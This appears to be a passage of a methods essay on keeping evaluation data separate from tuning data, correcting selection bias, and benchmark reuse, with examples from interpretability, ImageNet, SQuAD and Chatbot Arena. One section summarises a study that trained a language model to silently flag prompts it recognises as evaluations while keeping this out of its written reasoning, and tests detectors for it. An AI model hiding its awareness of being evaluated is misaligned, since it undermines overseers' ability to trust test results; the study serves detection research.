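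An error of 0.02 would be minor for a single feature, but averaging over many features would not remove it, because the overlap affects all of them in the same direction. The overlap could also distort a comparison between explainers, because one that copies details from its examples would gain more than one that looks for a general pattern. The overlap can't be detected from the scores, but comparing the two lists of texts would have revealed it.

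### Dividing the 1,000 snippets

The researcher with the 1,000 snippets could have avoided most of her problems by dividing them before she scored anything.

Excluding every used example would begin with a log of every snippet that any step has touched, including informal steps such as reading the scorer's mistakes. The log also has to cover files made from the snippets. *The Holdout Is a One-Way Door* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a project to recognise songs in live concert recordings, and applies the rule that a derived file has the same status as its sources. If a threshold comes from a search that included test results, nobody can use those results to test it. One check in that project found that a recorded value matched a recalculated one, but only because both came from the same contaminated computation.

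Without a log, a strict rule can exclude examples that were never used. The colleague who wanted to check the old description didn't know which of the 70 active snippets the explainer had been given, so he must treat all 70 as used. With a log, he would have had 30 unused snippets for the check.

The log should also record what each snippet was used for. Meiklejohn argues that once researchers have seen an example's result, they can't use that example to test claims the result influenced, but can still use it to test others. Snippets used to choose an explainer prompt can't test that prompt or any later version of it. They can still be used in an unrelated study, as long as it doesn't inherit any settings from the first. If it is unclear whether a result influenced a claim, Meiklejohn treats the example as used.

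Next she decides which snippets have to stay together. Meiklejohn's first split kept every pair of performances in either the training set or the test set, but performance A could appear with B in training and with C in the test. Kriegeskorte and colleagues recommend separating whole scanning runs, because measurements within a run share some of their noise. The right unit depends on the claim:

| Claim to test | What must stay in one part |
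|---|---|
| A description holds on new text | All snippets from the same document |
| A circuit handles new wordings | All prompts from the same template |
| A probe recognises the professions of new people | All texts about the same person |
| A probing method works on new concepts | All tasks about the same concept |
| An explainer works on new features | All snippets for the same feature |

Chen used the last of these units when she built a small scorer from 500 features, with 360 for training, 40 for deciding when to stop training and 100 for testing. Larger units support broader claims but provide less independent evidence. If prompts from the same template mostly succeed or fail together, 1,000 prompts from 50 templates give her little more evidence than one prompt from each template would.

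She also looks for near-duplicates, which an exact comparison of files would miss. In Meiklejohn's project, one concert could exist as a lossless file, an MP3 and a stream recording, each with different track boundaries. Suppose 11 of her 70 active snippets are slightly different copies of an installer's warning not to stop the installation. She keeps one, which leaves 60 distinct active snippets. For simplicity, assume these all come from different documents. Her results will now describe distinct texts, with a common notice counted only once. If she wanted her results to describe web text as it occurs, she could keep all 11 copies and put them in the same part.

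Then she assigns the snippets to three parts, for explaining, tuning and final testing. She sorts the 60 active snippets by activation strength, takes them three at a time and assigns one of each three at random to each part. Every part gets 20 snippets with a similar range of strengths. Inactive snippets are plentiful, so she assigns 20 of them to tuning and 200 to the final test, keeping each document within one part. The standard error of balanced accuracy, if the accuracy is p on both kinds of snippet, is

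½ × √( p(1 − p)/active snippets + p(1 − p)/inactive snippets )

At an accuracy of 0.8, this is 0.063 with 20 of each kind and 0.047 with 20 active and 200 inactive snippets.

She can now try her five explainer prompts on the tuning part. If they are equally good, the top score there may be up to about 0.07 too high, but she doesn't report that score as her result. She then freezes the description, the prompt, the scorer's version, the scoring rule and the list of test snippets, and runs the final test once. If the result disappoints her and she changes the prompt, those test snippets become tuning data for the new version.

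Finally, she reports that of 1,000 snippets, she dropped 10 as duplicates and used 20 for explaining, 40 for tuning and 220 for the final test. The remaining 710 are all inactive. To find another 20 active ones, she would need to download about 290 more snippets, and far more for a typical SAE feature.

### Why scores must not decide what is excluded

At each of these steps, the researcher excludes a snippet because of how she used it, regardless of its score. If she dropped only the low scorers, she would be selecting the high ones. Suppose she starts with the pool of features that has an average score of 0.60, a standard deviation of 0.10 and a reliability of 0.5. If she removes the bottom tenth as "broken", the remaining features average 0.620 on their old scores and 0.610 on new ones. The 0.620 overestimates the average for the remaining features, and both figures overestimate the average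 for the pool. If she instead removes the top tenth because those features look suspiciously good, the averages are 0.580 and 0.590, so the remaining features seem to improve when she scores them again.

Ambroise and McLachlan saw this effect in the colon data. When they deleted a group of samples with doubtful labels, the estimated selection bias almost disappeared. But they pointed out that if someone deletes every sample that is hard to classify, the error will be close to zero whichever genes the classifier uses.

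Sorting examples by score causes a similar problem, even if all of them are kept. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for when writing or reviewing* describes a study in which a treatment does not change the average firing rate of a group of neurons. The researchers then divide the neurons by their activity before the treatment. The quiet neurons appear to speed up and the active ones to slow down, but regression to the mean would produce the same pattern without any treatment.

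The researcher may have good reason to remove a garbled snippet. She can do so safely if she writes down what counts as garbled before any scoring and applies that rule to all 1,000 snippets without looking at the verdicts. In the original story, she inspected only the scorer's eight mistakes, so garbled snippets that the scorer got right stayed in.

Excluding every scored example, whatever its score, avoids this problem but can still leave an unrepresentative remainder. If a share u of the source has been used, then

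average of remainder − average of source = u/(1 − u) × (average of source − average of used examples)

When the used examples are a random sample, the two averages on the right are equal apart from chance, and the remaining examples are representative. In the original story, the used examples were not a random sample. The explainer got the 20 snippets with the strongest activations, and the researcher scored 20 of the other 50. Suppose the scorer accepts 95 per cent of the strongest 20 and 80 per cent of the other 50, or 84.3 per cent overall. The 30 unused snippets all come from the weaker group, so a fresh test on them will give about 80 per cent. This is accurate for weaker activations but about four points too low for the feature as a whole.

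She can't fix this by giving more weight to strong activations, because none of the unused snippets has a strong activation. She has to either get new text or limit her claim to weaker activations. If she had drawn the explainer's snippets at random from every level of activation strength, the unused ones would have been representative.

Excluding every used example has little effect on the pool if only a small share of the source has been used. Chen found stored scoring runs on Neuronpedia for only 12 of the first 1,200 features of one SAE for the Gemma 2 model. Even if users had picked those 12 because they were unusually clear, leaving them out would hardly change the average.

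### Separation in recent interpretability work

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a public benchmark for methods that locate circuits and concepts inside language models. It separates the examples used to develop a method from those used to test it. Each of its four tasks has a training set for finding a circuit or concept, a validation set for tuning, and two test sets. One test set is public so that researchers can try out ideas quickly. The other is private, and researchers have to submit their circuits, or the locations of their concepts, for the benchmark's system to score.

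For indirect object identification, the Mary-and-John task, the private set uses names and objects that appear in neither the public training set nor the public test set. A method that works only for the names it was developed on should do worse on the private set. Mueller and colleagues also chose two of the four tasks because interpretability researchers had hardly studied them. They reasoned that repeated work on the same tasks can produce methods that suit only those tasks.

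Once a group has used the public test set to improve its method, that set is tuning data, and only the private score is a held-out result. Repeated submissions can make the private score less reliable too, since each one returns some information about the private set. The private set may also be too small to give a precise score. The benchmark's multiple-choice task has only 260 prompts, so four equal sets would have 65 each, giving a standard error of 0.05 at an accuracy of 0.8.

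Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, separated choosing a probe's layer from testing the probe. They trained the language model Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign in its answer when it recognises a prompt as an evaluation, and not to mention evaluation in its written reasoning. They used the sign to label each prompt, then tested whether interpretability methods could predict the label from activations recorded before the sign appeared.

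A probe can read any of the model's layers, and choosing the layer that best predicted the sign would have inflated the probe's score. The researchers instead chose each probe's layer using the original model, before the extra training. Another language model had labelled the original model's reasoning for evidence that it recognised an evaluation, and the researchers picked the layer using labels held out from the probe's training. They kept those layers for the test on the retrained model. For a second method, which translates activations into words, they averaged over layers 24 to 58, a range taken from earlier research.

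They measured success by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen prompt with the sign gets a higher score than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The best probe had a median AUC of 0.661 over four benchmarks. That figure is probably still somewhat too high, because they had fixed only the layers in advance. They used results on the same four benchmarks to choose this probe from ten candidates and to choose where in the text it reads the activations from 11 possible positions. But they concluded that none of the methods was reliable, and inflated scores make that conclusion harder to reach.

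They did not freeze the settings of a third method, in which a language model trained for the purpose answers questions about activations. The method had 18 possible readouts, and they reported the one with the highest median AUC on the four test benchmarks, 0.632. The same readout scored 0.362 without the special training, but part of that 0.270 advantage came from choosing the readout that best suited the trained version. When the untrained version also used its own best readout of the 18, it scored 0.580, and the advantage fell to 0.052. If they had chosen the readout on other data, as they did with the probes' layers, the choice would not have inflated either score.

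## The case for reusing examples with fresh measurements or corrections

Excluding used examples removes a bias but leaves a smaller test set, and the extra noise can do more damage than the bias did. Suppose a researcher has N examples, of which n are fresh, and the scores of single examples have a standard deviation of σ. If she averages over all N, and reuse shifts that average by b, her expected squared error is

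b² + σ²/N

If she keeps only the fresh examples, it is σ²/n. Exclusion gives the smaller error only when

size of b > σ × √(1/n − 1/N)

With σ = 0.3, N = 500 and n = 100, the right-hand side is about 0.027. Discarding 400 examples is therefore worthwhile only if reuse shifts the average by more than about 2.7 points on a 100-point scale.

This threshold is highest when examples are scarce, so the argument matters most for rare behaviours. For a common behaviour, the researcher can collect 5,000 examples and keep 1,000 fresh, which puts the threshold below 0.009. For the "stop" feature, she had 60 distinct active snippets, and only 20 were still fresh after explaining and tuning. Yes-or-no verdicts that are right 80 per cent of the time have a standard deviation of 0.4, so the threshold for this feature is 0.073.

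Wu (2026), in *Split the Labor*, shows how much a labelled collection can shrink before evaluation. The paper tests a system outside interpretability, in which a language model reads the documents attached to a closed case and infers the reason for the outcome. Wu started with 1,000 labelled cases, of which 991 had documents and 162 passed an eligibility filter. Wu used 129 of these to estimate how common each reason was and kept 33 for the evaluation. Wu warns that with only 33 cases, a gap of 0.05 in the main accuracy score could be sampling noise, and that the results are only a descriptive case report.

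Wu also disclosed that another labelled set, the "audit" set, had been used to choose the language model, and so reported results on a different set. But according to the paper, it would be better to report results on both sets and state which one had influenced the choice. The 129 cases might have been reusable too. Four of the six variants Wu compared don't use the estimated frequencies. If nobody had tuned those four on the 129 cases, Wu could have compared them on all 162 and cut the standard error by more than half.

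Averaging over many features weakens the case for reuse, because it reduces noise without removing a shared bias. In delphi, the explainer had already seen ten of the 50 test texts. For a single feature, dropping those ten would reduce the error only if including them raised the share of accepted texts by more than 0.028, and it could raise that share by at most 0.04. For an average over 100 features with independent noise, the threshold falls to 0.0028.

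The researcher rarely knows b. She could estimate it by subtracting the average of the fresh examples from the average of all N, but the standard error of this difference is σ × √(1/n − 1/N), which equals the threshold. When the bias is close to the threshold, she can't tell from her own data which side it is on. She needs outside knowledge of the bias, or a way to remove it while keeping the examples.

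### ImageNet-v2 measured again

The most thorough example of such a repair is ImageNet-v2, an image-recognition dataset whose new images were matched to the original ones by annotators' votes. Candidates were collected from Flickr, and images were sorted by approval rate into bands 20 points wide. New images were then drawn to copy the original distribution in each class. If 40 per cent of the original goldfish images had approval rates between 60 and 80 per cent, four of the ten new goldfish images came from that band. By these votes, the average approval rate was 71 per cent for the original images and 73 per cent for the new ones, but models were 11.7 points less accurate on the new set.

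Engstrom and colleagues suspected that the matching had favored images whose votes were high by chance, so they collected new votes on both sets. Each annotator saw a grid of 48 images and selected those that matched a label. The grid mixed ten original images, ten from ImageNet-v2, 22 other candidates from Flickr and six controls that did not match the label. Forty different people judged every image. At about 20 cents a grid, the annotators' pay would have totaled roughly $8,000.

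The original images now averaged 85.2 per cent and the new ones 80.7 per cent, so the new images, which had led by two points, trailed by 4.5. Both averages rose, probably because Engstrom and colleagues had hired only annotators with good records. This should not have favoured either set, since annotators couldn't tell which set an image came from.

The new votes exposed the mismatch without showing how much of the accuracy drop it had caused. To find out, Engstrom and colleagues estimated how accurate models would be on ImageNet-v2 if its images had the same approval rates as the originals:

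adjusted accuracy = sum over approval levels of (accuracy on new images at that level × share of original images at that level)

Suppose a model gets 80 per cent of high-approval images right and 40 per cent of low-approval ones. If 70 per cent of the new images have high approval, its accuracy on them is 68 per cent. If 90 per cent of the original images have high approval, its adjusted accuracy on those is 76 per cent, and the difference in the share of high-approval images accounts for eight percentage points of any drop.

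Engstrom and colleagues first used the observed share of the 40 votes as the approval level, which halved the gap. Some bias remained, because a share based on 40 votes is also noisy. When they repeated the calculation with fewer votes per image, the adjusted accuracy fell for every model, as expected if noise was still obscuring part of the mismatch.

They removed more of the bias with the jackknife, a method that measures how an estimate changes when one observation is left out. If n votes produce a bias of c/n, then n − 1 votes produce a bias of c/(n − 1), and

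(n − 1) × (c/(n − 1) − c/n) = c/n

If the bias is proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of votes, then the change from leaving out one vote, multiplied by n − 1, equals the bias of the full estimate. In this data the bias shrank slightly more slowly than 1/n, so the jackknife probably removed too little. A third approach was to model the votes directly, treating each image's count as a random draw around a true approval rate, with a mixture of Beta distributions for the true rates, and then to fit a smooth curve for accuracy at each true rate.

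| Method | Remaining accuracy gap (points) |
|---|---|
| No correction | 11.7 |
| Adjustment by the share of 40 new votes | 5.7 |
| The same, with the jackknife | 4.6 |
| Model of the true approval rates | 3.6 ± 1.5 |

By the last estimate, the mismatch explains 8.1 of the 11.7 points. The estimate was similar with fewer votes or more complex mixtures. It treats annotators as interchangeable, although some approve more images than others whatever they are shown, and Engstrom and colleagues think that allowing for this might explain more of the gap. Even with new votes, the two sets of images would still differ because the original images had satisfied two groups of annotators, years apart and perhaps with different standards, while the new images had satisfied only the second group.

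### Choosing on some runs and reporting the others

A researcher can avoid a second round of scoring by recording several runs or judge votes for each candidate at the start, using some of them to make her choice, and reporting the rest.

For a feature, answers on different texts can serve as repeated votes. In the earlier example, the researcher scored each feature on 48 texts and kept the top tenth. Their scores averaged 0.776, but their true average was 0.688. If she ranks the features on 24 of the texts and reports their scores on the other 24, she gets an unbiased average without scoring any more texts. But the ranking is less reliable, with an R of 1/3 instead of 1/2, so it picks slightly worse features. Their true average is 0.672, which is 0.016 lower.

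She can recover some precision by cross-fitting, which means swapping the two halves, repeating the procedure and averaging the two results. She may pick different features each time, so the average describes her selection method more than the features picked in either run. In simulations of A/B tests, Berman and colleagues found that cross-fitting was the best way to remove bias from the winner's score when the options were about equally good. When one option was far ahead, the uncorrected score did best, because there was little bias to remove and most corrections add variance.

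Splitting the runs works only if their errors are independent, and runs that share a random seed or prompt wording also share errors. The researcher can guard against this by using one set of prompt wordings to choose and another to report, ideally with a different judge model for each.

She also has to split the runs before she chooses. If she has already chosen using all the votes, splitting them afterwards achieves nothing unless she still has the votes for every rejected candidate. If she does, she can choose again from the full pool using half of the votes.

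### Splitting a single number

Sometimes the researcher has only one number per example, such as how often a feature fired in a text sample. Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues (2023), in *Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions*, show how to split such a number into two independent parts that follow the same kind of distribution. They developed the method for problems where each observation has its own unknown value, so holding out some observations reveals nothing about the others. They apply it, for example, to checking clusters of cells found from gene activity. *Generalized Data Thinning Using Sufficient Statistics* (2023) later proved that ordinary sample splitting is a special case of the same idea.

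The simplest case is a count X that follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ, which describes events that occur independently at a steady rate. For each event, the researcher flips a coin that lands heads with probability ε. She calls the number of heads X₁ and the number of tails X₂. The probability of getting a heads and b tails is

e^(−λ) × λ^(a+b)/(a+b)! × (a+b)!/(a! b!) × ε^a × (1 − ε)^b

which rearranges to

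[e^(−ελ) × (ελ)^a/a!] × [e^(−(1−ε)λ) × ((1−ε)λ)^b/b!]

The first bracket is the Poisson probability of a with mean ελ, and the second is the Poisson probability of b with mean (1 − ε)λ. Because the joint probability is their product, X₁ and X₂ are independent.

Suppose a feature fires 12 times in a sample, and a researcher flips a fair coin for each firing to split them into groups of seven and five. She can use the seven, along with the first-group counts for all other features, to pick the features that fire most. She then doubles the five to estimate that this feature would fire ten times in another sample of the same size. If she had picked the feature for its full count of 12, that count would probably have been too high an estimate.

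But firings cluster in practice, since a document that contains "don't stop" once may well contain it again. When the variance of a count is larger than its mean, the two parts have a covariance of

ε(1 − ε) × (variance of X − mean of X)

This is positive, so a feature that scored too high by chance in one part tends to do so in the other, and some of the selection bias remains. Counting documents instead of firings would reduce this bias.

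For normally distributed scores, the researcher draws X₁ from a normal distribution with mean εx and variance ε(1 − ε)σ², and takes X₂ = x − X₁. To do this, she has to know the noise variance σ². Neufeld and colleagues show that if she uses a wrong value v, the two parts have covariance ε(1 − ε)(σ² − v). She could easily make v too large by using the variance of all the features' scores, which also includes real differences between features. The covariance is then negative, so the features she picks will look worse than they are.

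Researchers can thin a total of yes votes by drawing some of the votes at random without replacement. This gives the same result as splitting the recorded votes, so it helps when a project has published "seven out of ten" without the individual verdicts. A single yes-or-no verdict can't be thinned. Most stored detection results have one verdict per text, so the only way to get a fresh measurement of an individual text is to run the scorer again.

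### Weighting by the chance of being included

A selected sample can still be used to estimate the average score of the whole pool if the researcher knows each example's probability of being selected. She divides each score by that probability, adds up the results and divides the total by the size of the pool. An example with a one-in-five chance of selection therefore counts five times, once for itself and four times for similar examples left out of the sample.

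Take the 70 active snippets of the "stop" feature, before removing duplicates. The scorer accepts 95 per cent of the 20 strongest and 80 per cent of the other 50, or 84.3 per cent overall. Suppose the researcher keeps all 20 strong snippets and draws each of the others with probability 0.2, which gives her ten. She can expect the scorer to accept 19 of the strong ones and eight of the weak ones. The plain average is 27/30, or 0.90, which is too high. The weighted average is

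(19/1 + 8/0.2) / 70 = 59/70 = 0.843

The method does not require a model of the noise. It works even if the inclusion probabilities depended on noisy old scores, as long as she knows them and none is zero. If she had taken only the strong snippets, weighting could not have made up for the missing weak ones. Very small probabilities are also a problem because a few heavily weighted examples then dominate the result. By the usual formula for unequal weights, the 30 snippets here give about as much information as 18 drawn with equal probability.

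*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses this tool to estimate how well a written description predicts a neuron's activation across a whole collection of images. Each description is scored by the correlation between the activation and human judgements of whether the described concept is present. Having three people judge every image for a single description would cost about $600. Most concepts are rare, so a small random sample may contain no example of the concept and give no usable estimate.

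They therefore showed raters more of the informative images. An image's chance of selection rose with the neuron's activation multiplied by a guess about whether the concept was present, made by an image model that needs little compute. They added a small constant so that every image had some chance of selection. They then weighted each judgement by the image's chance of selection under uniform sampling divided by its actual chance. In both simulations and a test with paid raters, this reached a similar error to uniform sampling with about 30 times fewer labels. The test with paid raters covered only five neurons, chosen for clear concepts such as "lizard", so the saving may be smaller for vaguer descriptions. If no such image model is available, they suggest sampling by activation alone, which also beat uniform sampling.

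Oikarinen and colleagues also corrected the votes themselves. They estimated that a rater was wrong 13 per cent of the time and assumed that a concept was present in 1 per cent of images. If three raters out of three say yes, the odds that the concept is present are

(0.01/0.99) × (0.87/0.13)³ ≈ 3.0

or a probability of 0.75. If only two of the three say yes, the probability is 0.06, although a majority vote would count the concept as present. This is the same logic as shrinking a high score toward the average of its pool. In their tests it cut the number of ratings needed for a given accuracy by a further factor of about five. It relies on raters making independent mistakes, and several people may misread the same confusing image.

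### Allowing for the cutoff

If the old scores of the selected examples are all that survives, the researcher can still use the selection rule itself. Suppose she kept a feature because it scored above a cutoff c. An ordinary estimate treats its score x as a draw from every score the feature could have received. Inference conditional on the selection treats x as a draw only from the scores above c, since she would not otherwise have reported it. With normal noise, the best-fitting lasting value is the one that satisfies

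average of all scores above c that the feature could have received = x

In the earlier example, the cutoff was 0.728 and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.071. For a feature that scored 0.776, the conditional estimate is about 0.70, close to the 0.688 given by shrinkage toward the pool average. For a feature that scored 0.74, shrinkage gives 0.67, but the conditional estimate falls to about 0.33, well below the 0.50 that a scorer would get by guessing. A poor feature that passed the cutoff through extraordinary luck would score just above it, and the conditional method doesn't account for how rare such features are. Berman and colleagues found that a hybrid method reduced this instability but gave wider confidence intervals than necessary.

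Shrinkage avoids the problem by using the rest of the pool. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) explains when it is enough by itself. If a researcher scores many features once each and reports the best, the shrunken estimates need no further correction for the cutoff, provided she has a good model of how lasting values vary across features. If she instead scores one feature many times and reports only the runs that came out well, she has to model that selection explicitly. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues tested two forms of shrinkage on 167 product experiments that Meta had run twice. The better one reduced the average error by 21 per cent compared with the raw results. Their 90 per cent intervals were about as reliable with the correction as without it.

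If a team uses a probe to choose which texts to label and then evaluates the probe on those labels, it can also correct for the selection by modelling it. Cook (2016), in *ROC curves and nonrandom data*, simulated this situation for classifiers in general, drawing 1,000 cases and keeping the 500 that the classifier scored highest. The classifier had an AUC of 0.830 on random cases but only 0.719 on the cases it had selected, because the selection had removed the easy negatives. A model that allowed for the selection brought the average back to 0.830. The corrected estimates varied more from sample to sample, with a standard deviation of 0.027 against 0.018 for random cases, so 500 selected cases gave about as precise an estimate as 220 random ones.

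The correction worked less well when a different classifier had chosen the cases. In one of Cook's simulations, it raised the AUC from 0.683 to 0.779, still well short of 0.830. The model also assumes normal distributions. Every method in this group needs an explicit selection rule. A researcher who dropped snippets because they "looked ambiguous" has no cutoff to put in the formula.

### A test set that can answer many questions

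These corrections deal with a choice that somebody has already made. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, protect a test set in advance, so that a researcher can consult it repeatedly and change her method after each answer. She works freely with a training set, but an algorithm called Thresholdout stands between her and the held-out set. Each question asks for an average score between 0 and 1, such as the accuracy of a new explainer prompt. The algorithm works as follows:

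1. Set a budget B, a threshold T and a noise scale s. Add random noise of scale 2s to T to get a working threshold.
2. For each question, compute the average on the training set and the average on the held-out set.
3. Compare the gap between the two averages with the working threshold plus new noise of scale 4s.
4. If the gap is no larger, return the training average.
5. If the gap is larger, return the held-out average plus noise of scale s. Reduce B by one and draw a new working threshold.
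6. When B reaches zero, stop answering.

Suppose T is 0.04, setting the noise aside for now. If a prompt scores 0.85 in training and 0.84 on the held-out set, the researcher receives 0.85 and learns only that the two averages are close. If a prompt scores 0.92 in training and 0.80 on the held-out set, she receives a number near 0.80 and uses up one unit of the budget. The noise makes each answer almost independent of any single held-out example, so she can't gradually fit her prompts to chance features of that set.

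The budget limits the number of overfitted prompts, and she can test far more than that. Dwork and colleagues prove that the total number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided B grows more slowly than the square of that size. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, presents this as an alternative to requiring researchers to fix their analysis in advance. He considers that requirement too restrictive for modern data analysis, in which each result suggests the next step.

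For test sets as small as those in interpretability, though, the proven guarantee is out of reach. If each answer is to be within τ of the truth, with a probability of at least 1 − β that all m answers are, their theorem holds for a held-out set of about

1,536 × B × ln(4m/β) / τ²

examples. For five prompts, a budget of one, a margin of 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, that is about 920,000. With a million prompts it would only triple, which shows what the method is for. A standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) requires just 265 examples to test five prompts that the researcher fixed in advance. The theorem covers the worst case, and the algorithm may work with far fewer examples in practice, but then the proof offers no protection.

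Dwork and colleagues have another result that suits small sets better. If everything a researcher has learned from the held-out set fits into k yes-or-no answers, her chance of a misleading final result rises by a factor of at most 2^k. Suppose she wants at most a 5 per cent chance of overestimating an accuracy by more than 0.1. By Hoeffding's inequality, she needs about 150 examples if she has never consulted the set, and about 323 if she has already received five pass-or-fail answers. A benchmark could therefore stay useful for longer if it withheld exact scores during development.

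Thresholdout also allows reused examples in its training set. The theorem places no conditions on that set, so it can consist entirely of snippets the researcher has already scored and inspected. The held-out set, however, must be a random sample that no earlier step has used, and the algorithm can't restore a held-out set that people have already tuned on.

Interpretability researchers do not appear to have adopted Thresholdout, data thinning or conditional inference in their evaluations. They are more familiar with using separate data to make a choice and to report the result. For example, Donnelly and colleagues chose their probes' layers using the original model. MIB's private test set would be a natural place to try limited answers, since researchers may submit to it many times.

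### What a new score leaves unchanged

A fresh measurement corrects the scores of the chosen examples but doesn't make those examples typical of their pool. According to *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), the most common way to test a description of a neuron in an image model may be to show human raters the images that activate the neuron most strongly and ask whether the description fits. This measures recall, the share of those images that the description covers, but can't reveal whether the description also fits many images that don't activate the neuron. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) found that the 15 most strongly activating images accounted for an average of 0.258 per cent of a neuron's total effect, and the top 100 for 1.522 per cent. New raters could settle whether a description fits those 15 images, but more than 99 per cent of the neuron's effect would,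 on average, remain untested.

Rerunning the two equally good methods, A and B, on the examples where A had failed also left B with an unfair lead. The researcher could remove that lead by adding examples that A had passed. If she took a random fifth of those, ran both methods on them and counted each one five times, both methods would average 0.50.

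## The case that reuse does little harm in practice

Excluding used examples or correcting for their selection takes effort, which is wasted if the bias is tiny. The best evidence that the bias is often tiny comes from machine-learning benchmarks. Researchers tuned their models against the same few test sets for years, despite warnings that this would inflate the scores. When others later built new test sets to check, the models that had led on the old sets generally led on the new ones too.

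### New test sets for old benchmarks

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, rebuilt the test sets of ImageNet and a second image-recognition benchmark, CIFAR-10, after almost ten years of heavy use. They took new images from the original sources, followed the original labelling instructions, and ended up with 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and the 10,000 images of ImageNet-v2. They then compared the old and new scores of models from a decade of research. The difference for any one model has three parts:

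old score − new score = (old score − true accuracy on old source) + (true accuracy on old source − true accuracy on new source) + (true accuracy on new source − new score)

The drop in accuracy on new images has three possible parts: the harm from reuse, a difference in difficulty between the old and new test sets, and chance. With test sets of this size, chance could explain only about one percentage point. Recht and colleagues couldn't separate the other two parts using one model's scores, so they looked at the trend across models. Later models had been through more rounds of tuning on the same images. If tuning had inflated their scores, they should have lost more accuracy than the older models on new images.

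They lost less. Every model's accuracy fell, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the models with the highest old scores tended to fall least. In percentage points, the fitted lines were

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

On CIFAR-10, the best model's accuracy fell from 98.4 per cent on the old test set to 95.5 on the new one, while that of a method that predates modern image networks fell from 85.6 to 73.1. The rankings barely changed. On ImageNet, the top model dropped to third and the fourth rose to first, but only 0.4 points had separated them on the old set. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, concludes that anyone who wanted to do well on the new sets should apparently have kept improving on the old ones.

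A difference in difficulty between the old and new test sets, like the one Engstrom and colleagues found in ImageNet-v2, could still hide some overfitting, because strong models may handle harder images better for reasons unrelated to reuse. A reconstruction of the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) is a cleaner test because the new set closely matched the old one. In SQuAD, a model reads a Wikipedia passage and a question, then finds the words in the passage that answer the question. The main score, F1, measures how much the model's words overlap with a reference answer.

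Miller (2022), in *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, sampled 48 new articles from the list used to build SQuAD. He took the text as it stood around SQuAD's release in 2016, processed it with the original code, and paid crowdworkers to write questions and answers under nearly the same protocol. He then ran 25 models from the SQuAD leaderboard, exactly as submitted, on the resulting 7,938 examples.

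The line relating new scores to old ones had a slope of 1.0. Scores fell by 0.3 to 2.3 points among the six models in Miller's summary. The models ranked first, second, third and 22nd of the 25 models kept their places, and those ranked 13th and 18th each fell by one.

Miller also compared the hidden test set with SQuAD's development set, which had public answers and which researchers had used heavily to choose between models. Scores on the two sets matched closely, with a slope of 0.99. One model, which had been trained on the development set, did much better on that set than on the test set. Years of choosing between models had therefore inflated scores far less than training on the answers did. The overlap in delphi, where the explainer had already seen ten of the 50 test texts, is closer to training than to choosing between models.

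Changing the source of the text lowered scores far more than reuse did. When Miller built more test sets the same way from other sources, the models' scores fell by an average of 3.0 points on *New York Times* articles, 12.6 on Reddit posts and 14.0 on Amazon reviews.

### Why years of tuning did so little

In theory, reuse could have done severe harm. If researchers fix k models in advance and test them all on n examples, the largest error is on the order of √(log k / n). If they choose each model in response to earlier scores, it can be on the order of √(k/n). With 1,000 models and ImageNet's 50,000 images, these are about 0.01 and 0.14.

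A researcher could get near the second figure only by extracting information from the test set very efficiently, for example by submitting many models that guess at random, keeping the ones that happen to beat chance, and combining those by majority vote. Real researchers mostly ignore their failures and build on whatever scored best. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) cites Blum and Hardt's argument that researchers overfit less if they only check whether a model beats the previous best.

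Mania and colleagues add another explanation, that competing models make similar mistakes. They compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85 per cent of the images, whereas models of the same accuracy with independent errors would have done so on only 62 per cent. All 66 models were right on 27.8 per cent of the images and all were wrong on 4.7 per cent.

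If a test set happens to contain too many easy images, it raises the scores of similar models together, and the luck cancels when someone compares them. Let s be the share of examples on which two methods are both right or both wrong. For two equally accurate methods, the difference between their scores has a standard error of √((1 − s)/n). If a researcher tests k equally good methods, all equally similar to each other, and keeps the best, its score will be too high by about

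h × √((1 − s)/(2n))

where h is the average largest value among k draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.16 for five draws and 3.24 for 1,000.

For ImageNet, with s = 0.85, picking the best of 1,000 equally good models inflates its score by only 0.4 percentage points. The new test sets were too small to detect an error that small. If the models' errors were independent, the inflation would still be only 0.6 points, so most of the protection comes from having 50,000 images. Mania and colleagues' calculation supports this. Without allowing for similarity between models, they could guarantee with 95 per cent confidence that a test set of this size is enough to score about 257,000 models, fixed in advance, to within one point each. Allowing for similarity roughly quadrupled the number of models.

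### Fifty variants on Chatbot Arena

A dispute in 2025 raised the same question for language models. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, shows users answers from two anonymous models and asks which is better. It fits ratings to the votes with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that one model beats another depends on the gap between their ratings:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

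A lead of 100 points therefore means winning 64 per cent of the votes.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies privately tested many variants of a model on the Arena and were free to publish only the best. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the period leading up to the release of Llama 4. They proved that if ratings vary at all, the highest of two or more ratings has a higher expected value than a single rating. To estimate the size of the gain, they simulated variants with an average rating of 1,200. LMArena, which runs the Arena, objected to a version of the resulting graph in which testing 20 variants added 100 points. The paper's text now gives a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants, but its summary still gives about 100 for ten.

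LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, says that the graph it criticises was made by drawing ratings from a normal distribution with an arbitrary spread, and that this spread determined the result. LMArena instead started from real Arena data and simulated votes on identical variants, so any difference between their ratings had to be noise.

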